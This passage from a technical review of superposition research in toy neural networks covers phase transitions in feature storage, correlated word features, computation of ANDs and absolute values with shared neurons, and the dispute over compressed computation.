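This solution assumes that a network treats identical features identically. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Lihao Guo, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore found that this is true only if the network is wide enough. They trained ReLU output models on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average, with values between 0 and 2. In narrow networks, the features split into one group with vectors of substantial length and another with vectors close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width increased, the first group grew until it included every feature.

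The split arises because each additional feature adds noise to the outputs of all the features already stored. The total loss from noise grows roughly as r², where r is the number of stored features, while the loss avoided by storing them grows only in proportion to r. A narrow network therefore does best when it stores some features well and leaves the others out. Noise decreases with width, so above a critical width the network does best when it stores them all.

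Guo, Liu and Gore calculated that this critical width grows as E·log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. For their range of feature values, the constant factor is 1, which gives about 265 dimensions for E = 50 and n = 10,000. The trained networks stored every feature by 350 dimensions, or nearly 29 features per dimension. Narrower networks also stored more features than they had dimensions, so superposition occurs on both sides of the transition from partial to full representation.

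The loss behaves differently on the two sides:

| | Well below the critical width | Well above it |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of loss | Features left out | Interference between stored features |
| Effect of width m | Falls slowly | Falls as 1/m |
| Effect of active features E | Grows in proportion to E | Grows as E²·log(n/E) |

Increasing E from 50 to 100 would therefore double the loss in a narrow network but multiply it by about 3.5 in a wide one. The wide case matches the result of Cowsik and colleagues.

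Guo, Liu and Gore then made the frequencies unequal, with the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/i^ε. When ε is 0, all features are equally common. At 0.2, the most common of 10,000 features is about five times as common as the average. Networks stored features from most to least common, so they needed more width to store them all. But the loss was lower than with equal frequencies when the average number of active features was the same. Common features took up a larger share of the hidden space and suffered less interference. Scherlis and colleagues' allocation rule similarly favors more important features.

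The theory predicts the direction of these changes better than their size, and it fails when frequencies are very unequal. The transition stayed clear up to an exponent of about 1, but at an exponent of 2 the vector lengths varied continuously instead of forming two distinct groups. Word frequencies in English roughly follow a power law with an exponent near 1, so if features in a language model are distributed like words, they are near the limit of where this result holds.

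### Correlated and anticorrelated features

Elhage and colleagues created correlated sets by using one random draw to decide whether all the features in a set were zero. When the set was active, each feature still took its own random value. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature could be active at a time.

Toy Models of Superposition found that the way networks stored correlated features depended on how much room they had. With enough room, networks stored the features at right angles, even when the model as a whole used superposition. With less room, they placed the features side by side, so that each added to the other's output. With still less, they merged the features, storing their sum and losing their difference. Anticorrelated features tended to point in opposite directions.

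The two-feature, one-dimension model explains most of this. The table gives the loss for two equally important features, each active with probability 0.05, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. "Merged" means both weights are 1/√2.

| How the features occur | Store one | Antipodal pair | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.0160 | 0.0008 | 0.0160 |
| Always together | 0.0160 | 0.0167 | 0.0042 |
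| Never together | 0.0160 | 0 | 0.0167 |

Features in an antipodal pair interfere only when both are active, so mutually exclusive features never interfere, while features that always occur together interfere every time they are active. Merging works for features that occur together because their average is a fair estimate of each.

The arrangement of correlated features also depends on sparsity. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, very sparse features formed a hexagon with paired features next to each other. As the features became denser, the two in each pair gradually merged. On dense data the network did the same as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which the data vary most.

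Correlation doesn't always help a network compress its input. Guo, Liu and Gore varied how much the number of active features fluctuated between inputs, without grouping particular features together. Larger fluctuations raised the critical width, and in wide networks they also raised the loss. Inputs with many active features produce a lot of interference, and this kind of correlation gives no information about which features will be active. A network can benefit from correlation only when particular features tend to occur together.

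### Correlations in real text

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) replaced the artificial features with words. The features were the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, after removing very common words such as prepositions. Each training example covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and recorded only whether each word appeared. This produced about 1.62 million examples with known features and natural correlations. The network was the ReLU output model, with every word equally important.

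In this network, the input to the ReLU for word i is

‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i.

The middle term is interference. In the original account it is noise, but it becomes useful when the other active words are evidence for word i. The extreme case is two features that always have the same value x. With both weights at 1/√2, each output receives x/2 from its own feature and x/2 from the other, so both outputs equal x. More generally, if the data vary in only m directions, a linear network with m hidden dimensions can reconstruct every feature perfectly, because interference adds the part of each feature's value that its own contribution leaves out.

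This solution also needs smaller weights. To filter out interference with a ReLU, a network needs a vector of length about 1 for every feature it stores, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of stored features. For a projection onto m directions, the squared lengths add up to m. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the first sum can be up to ten times the second, so weight decay favours the projection. Real text only approximately fits into a small number of directions, so a network still needs its ReLU to remove the remaining errors.

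Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features with correlations arranged in a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten, it formed antipodal pairs, and with 12 dimensions, it gave each feature its own dimension.

The networks trained on text showed similar structure. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, as they did when the researchers applied PCA directly to the data. A linear decoder recovered 98 per cent of the variance of the months, although no two of their vectors were at right angles.

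The network relied on context to reconstruct some words, such as "Beatles". When the researchers activated "Beatles" alone, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real text, the network recovered more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the examples that contained it. A negative bias and the ReLU usually prevented the network from outputting "Beatles" when only the related words were present.

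However, even words with less than 30 per cent of their variance recovered formed meaningful clusters, so a network can place a word near related words without being able to reconstruct it well.

### How much of the 2022 account survives

The 2026 results extend the original account more than they overturn it. The 2022 experiments already contained helpful interference between correlated features, which were placed side by side or merged. But those features came in small sets and took independent values within each set, so merging two of them made them impossible to tell apart. Words share contexts in many partly overlapping ways, so a network can place "December" near "Christmas" and still distinguish them.

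Filtering also remained more common than purely linear storage. In one network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words that a linear decoder could recover and 4,073 that needed a nonlinear one. They counted a word as recovered if the decoder explained at least half its variance. The 522 were the most frequent words. Since there were fewer of them than dimensions, this result doesn't show a linear decoder recovering more features than the network has dimensions.

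Prieto and colleagues nevertheless call this linear superposition, because they define superposition as overlapping directions from which a decoder can recover the features. Shi and colleagues use the same definition, under which even PCA can count as superposition. Elhage and colleagues' statement that linear networks never use superposition is compatible with this, because it refers to storing more features than dimensions.

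The order of preference for correlated features also holds in part. As the networks grew wider, the months moved towards right angles, as the 2022 experiments would suggest. Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept their ordered arrangement for longer. However, the text experiments contradict the general idea that networks should keep overlaps as small as possible, because overlap between related features can be the better solution when space is tight or weight decay is strong.

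The main evidence linking these results to real language models is still that similar patterns appear in both. Other researchers had found clusters of related features and circles of months or weekdays in language models, and Prieto and colleagues obtained similar patterns from a second collection of web text. They also found both patterns in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. But they trained it to report which words had appeared so far, much like the original bag-of-words task, whereas language models normally learn to predict the next word.

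Circles can also arise without correlation in the input. Networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, arrange numbers in a circle because they use sines and cosines to calculate the answer. Prieto and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether the features in a circle occur together. Months do occur together in Wikipedia text, where January appears more often with February and December than with August.

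## Computing new features in superposition

The ReLU output model stores features but doesn't compute new ones. Problems 4.2, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.13 and 4.14 on Nanda's list concern neuron superposition, in which a layer computes more new features than it has neurons.

### The absolute value model

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to output the absolute value of every input:

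h = ReLU(W₁x)

y' = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Each feature is zero with probability S, as before, but an active feature now takes a value between −1 and 1. The matrices W₁ and W₂ learn independently. The network can't bypass its hidden ReLU here, as it did when it only had to compress its input, because it needs two ReLUs to compute one absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For x = −0.7, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.7.

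With n = 3 features and m = 6 neurons, the network learned exactly this solution, with a positive and a negative neuron for each feature. The main experiment used n = 100 features, m = 40 neurons and importances of 0.8^i. Forty neurons are enough for 20 features without sharing, and the top 20 features carry about 99 per cent of the total importance. On dense data, each neuron responded to one feature. Once the features were sparse enough, neurons responded to several features, and the network represented more features than it had neurons.

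At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while some of the others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small weights. Strong activations of such a neuron nearly always come from its primary feature, but weak ones can come from any of its features. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models.

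The experiment doesn't measure how much extra computation superposition provides. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by making the data sparser, which changes the task, so the losses at different sparsities aren't comparable.

### Asymmetric superposition

One of the trained networks shared neurons in an unexpected way. If a single neuron handles the positive side of feature 1 and the negative side of feature 2 with equal weights, it computes ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and sends the result to both outputs. Each feature then produces a full-size false signal in the other's output.

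The trained network used unequal weights instead. In the example that Elhage and colleagues give, the input weights are 2 and −1/2, and the output weights are 1/2 and 2:

| Active feature | Neuron | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| x_2 = −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

Feature 1 strongly interferes with feature 2's output, while feature 2 barely affects feature 1's. By itself this is worse than equal weights, because an error of 4 becomes 16 when squared. The network therefore used another neuron to inhibit output 2 whenever feature 1 was positive. If that neuron computes ReLU(x_1), an output weight of −4 cancels the false signal exactly. A more negative weight pushes the total below zero, and the output ReLU sets it to zero. When only one feature is active, the only remaining error is the 1/4 in output 1, which becomes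 1/16 when squared.

Two dedicated neurons could compute both sides without error, so this arrangement saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron is also used for other computations. Elhage and colleagues found two instances of the motif in one network, along with a few weights that they believed acted as small conditional biases. Problem 4.2 includes searching for more motifs when features are equally important or correlated, but there seem to be no published results.

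### Squares, maxima and logical functions

The closest work to a replication with other functions is *Experiments in Superposition*, a hackathon project in which Thaman, Rigg and colleagues (2023) planned to train networks on |x|, x², x AND y, x OR y, and max(|x|, |y|), using both ReLU and GELU. They report no result for |x|, so they didn't replicate the absolute value model.

For x², the ReLU network learned a balance of positive and negative weights, while the GELU network learned more extreme ones. For max(|x|, |y|), the ReLU network did worse than the GELU network, which surprised the researchers, and they suspected that the network had too few neurons. They provide mainly plots of the weights and give no network sizes or losses for these runs, so their evidence can't establish how many functions the networks computed per neuron or how accurately.

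The hidden layer of the absolute value model has no bias, so every hidden neuron switches on or off at exactly zero. With one active feature, the best the network can do for x² is therefore ReLU(c|x| + b), however many neurons it has. Nanda thought x² should need several neurons per feature, but extra neurons can't improve on this form without hidden biases, so a useful version of problem 4.3 needs to include them.

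GELU(x) + GELU(−x) is approximately 0.8x² near zero, so a network with two GELU neurons can compute 5(GELU(x/2) + GELU(−x/2)), which is within 0.05 of x² for x between −1 and 1. This might explain the extreme weights, and it makes x² a natural candidate for problem 4.11, which is to find a task where GELU and ReLU differ significantly.

A network could solve Problem 4.5 with bottleneck superposition alone. For inputs of 0 or 1, x_1 AND x_2 equals ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), which the output ReLU can calculate by itself, so the hidden layer only has to store the inputs. Good outputs therefore wouldn't show that the hidden neurons compute anything.

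For problem 4.6, two hidden neurons are enough for each pair, since max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) when neither input is negative. The hackathon experiment on max(|x|, |y|) seems to be the closest published attempt at this problem.

### Sharing neurons between ANDs

Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni closed the loophole by requiring a linear readout from the hidden layer. They began with a rough write-up, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, and expanded part of it with Lawrence Chan into *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). The task is to compute the AND of every pair of m binary features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

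In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features:

h = ReLU(number of active features in the subset − 1).

Each neuron outputs zero unless at least two of the features in its subset are active. To read the AND of two features, one averages the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

A small example with chosen subsets shows how this saves neurons. Eight features sit at the corners of a cube, and each neuron reads four of them. There is one neuron for each of the six faces, the six rectangles that cut the cube diagonally, and the two regular tetrahedra whose corners are corners of the cube, which makes 14 neurons. Any two features share exactly three neurons, and any three share exactly one.

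Suppose only A and B are active. All three neurons that contain both output 1, so the readout for "A and B" is 1. Of the three neurons that contain A and C, only one also contains B, so the readout for "A and C" is 1/3. No false readout is higher than that, so a cut-off of 1/2 gives the right answer for all 28 pairs with half as many neurons. With three active features, false readouts can reach 2/3 and the same cut-off fails, so the saving depends on sparsity.

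Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed limit on the number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons grows much more slowly than the number of ANDs, which grows as m². If each input arrives separately, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are already in superposition, it grows roughly as √m.

These results describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues point out that the first bound contains a factor of log⁸ m, which is about 25 billion for a million features. A million features have about 500 billion pairs, so the saving is about twentyfold even before counting other constants.

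The existence of suitable weights also doesn't show that training finds them. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every AND linearly readable, which they took as evidence that real networks may use something similar. Linear probes are commonly used as evidence, but if a probe can read an AND from an untrained layer, a successful probe doesn't show that a trained network uses that AND.

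*Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small network, with few neurons but plenty of parameters, to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, and describes the resulting circuits as dense. This work substantially answers problem 4.5 for AND. It also covers part of problem 4.13, where Nanda suggested computing the maximum of every pair of inputs, because the maximum of two binary inputs is their OR, which equals x_1 + x_2 minus their AND. There seem to be no published results for maxima of real-valued inputs, or for Nanda's other suggestion, a network that turns each input value from 1 to 5 into a separate output.

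### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

The number of sparse features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a layer can compute far fewer features than it can store. Computing m' features takes at least on the order of √(m' log m') neurons, while storing them can take as few as log m'.

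The argument counts possible tasks. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute 1,000 given features in any order, depending on its weights. There are 1000! orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂(1000!) bits, or about 8,530. A square matrix of 8-bit weights needs at least 33 rows to hold that much. Doubling the width quadruples the number of weights, so the minimum width grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. The published proof extends this to networks that make mistakes on some inputs.

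Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that compute any chosen list of pairwise ANDs using on the order of √m' log m' neurons, which is close to the minimum. The inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and the results are exact, so these layers can be stacked without accumulating errors. The basic version assumes a small fixed number of active features. Allowing v active features multiplies the number of neurons by roughly v2^v log m, and v2^v rises from 8 for two active features to 10,240 for ten.

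The lower bound is consistent with the construction of Hänni and colleagues, which computes all m²/2 pairs with about √m neurons. Their list of ANDs is fixed in advance, so the weights don't have to specify which ones to compute. Shi and colleagues stress that the lower bound applies to an architecture that can perform a whole family of tasks, with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. A network for one particular task can be smaller.

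We can also test whether trained networks learn these constructions. One of Adler and Shavit's methods sends each input to shared groups of neurons assigned to particular outputs. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) found this kind of routing in small networks trained on pairwise ANDs by looking at the signs of their weights.

When every AND has its own output unit, the hidden layer only needs to store the inputs, and the required width is small again. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates this width for random feature directions and k active features out of m. If log k is negligible compared with log m, the width ranges from 2k log m to 16k log m. The lower figure applies when all outputs must be correct with high probability and the bias is optimal. The higher one applies when the *expected number* of errors must approach zero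 and the bias is halfway between the values for one and two active inputs. The error criterion matters because the ANDs share stored features, so a rare unlucky input can make many outputs wrong at once. This raises the average number of errors without making errors common.

### The dispute over compressed computation

The best-known attempt to show that training produces computation in superposition turned out to be misleading. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a network with 50 ReLU neurons that had to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs. A fixed random matrix turned the inputs into a vector of 1,000 numbers. The neurons' results were added to this vector through a residual connection, and the transpose of the matrix then converted the sum into the 100 outputs.

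With one neuron per function, the network could compute 50 ReLUs perfectly but would have to leave out the other 50. The trained network spread its computations over shared neurons and had a lower loss than this baseline. The researchers suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than a solution using superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation".

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026; first presented at a 2025 workshop) traced the advantage to the random matrix. The matrix's directions are only nearly perpendicular, with typical overlaps of about 0.03, so each input leaks slightly into the other outputs. The paper showed that the neurons were in effect learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the mixing matrix M corrects for these leaks.

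Without M, the network did no better than the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with M fell back to the baseline as soon as training continued without it. With random mixing matrices, the advantage grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03. The neurons worked mostly in the 50 directions where M had the strongest effect. A plausible explanation is that shared neurons always leak signals between outputs, but in this network their leaks could cancel those from the random matrix, which made sharing less harmful.

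The explanation is incomplete. Weights built by hand from M alone beat the baseline but didn't match the trained network, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs. Still, a network that really computed 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons should have kept its advantage when M was removed.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then found a version that does appear to work. They removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x), and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. With squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 26 times lower than that of the strongest baseline without superposition. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 to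 8 gave a similarly even spread of errors.

The exponent matters because superposition replaces a few large errors with many small ones. An error of 1 adds 1 to the loss under either exponent. Fifty errors of 0.1 add a total of 0.5 when squared, but only 0.005 when raised to the fourth power.

The mechanism resembles Hänni and colleagues' construction. Each feature has a codeword of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A feature's input weights are about 0.34 for the neurons in its codeword and −0.02 for the others. A positive input therefore activates only the neurons in its codeword, while a negative input activates the other neurons very weakly. The output weights approximately invert the input weights.

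To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's codeword, and the strongest output switched to the second feature in every case. They also replaced the trained weights with a version built from the codewords and three adjustable numbers, which raised the loss by only 13 per cent. The network's outputs for positive inputs are about 81 per cent of the correct value, and this shrinking reduces the leaks into inactive features.

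Heimersheim co-authored all three papers, so the dispute is largely a group correcting its own earlier result. Outside the group, Shi and colleagues and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also describe the original advantage as coming from mixing and the later network as computing in superposition. The evidence supports both conclusions because they concern different losses.

It is still unclear why squared error was enough for superposition in the absolute value model but not in the compressed-computation model. A likely reason is that the absolute value model has a ReLU at the output, which removes negative interference. The compressed-computation model has a linear output, so all interference, positive or negative, counts as error.

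### More than one hidden layer

Problem 4.14 asks for a task that needs several hidden layers, and Nanda's example was max(|x|, |y|). In fact one hidden layer can compute it exactly, because

max(|x|, |y|) = (|x + y| + |x − y|)/2,

and each absolute value takes two ReLUs. The maximum of three numbers would be a better test. Its graph has creases that stop partway across the input space, whereas the crease made by a single hidden neuron runs all the way across.

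*Interpretability in Parameter Space* also trained a two-layer network, with 25 neurons in each layer, and found computations spread across both layers. This is not a clear example of computation in superposition over several layers, because a single layer can compute each of the network's ReLUs, and the network had the same random matrix and residual connection that caused the mixing in the one-layer version.

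Theory suggests that such examples are possible. Hänni and colleagues sketched a proof that a network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5 through many layers, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Their network alternates between layers that compute and layers that round off accumulated errors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether trained networks learn anything like these correction layers. Problem 4.14 has no clear published answer from a trained toy model.

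### What sharing does to the weights

Sharing neurons or dimensions also makes a network's weights harder to interpret. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, treats the ReLU output model as a very simple circuit that should connect each feature only to itself. The experiment used 100 features, 20 hidden dimensions and an activation probability of 0.02. The matrix WᵀW gives the effective connections between features, 100 of them intended and 9,900 unintended.

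If the network stores all 100 features with vectors of length 1, the unintended connections must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2. Olah and colleagues call these connections interference weights. When they trained two copies from different random starting points, the intended weights were large and positive in both, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

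In this simple case, one could separate the intended weights from the interference weights by size. That stopped working when the network had to imitate a more complicated circuit, ReLU(Ax + v), with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Some intended weights were then as small as the interference weights, so discarding small weights would also have removed parts of the circuit. Removing each weight in turn and measuring the change in loss is a better test, but it is impractical for large models because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features.

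Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all these findings as preliminary and low-confidence. They suspect that researchers can often ignore interference weights because these weights usually increase the loss or at least don't reduce it. The compressed-computation model is a reason for caution, because its connections between different features closely followed the mixing matrix, and the network lost its advantage without them.
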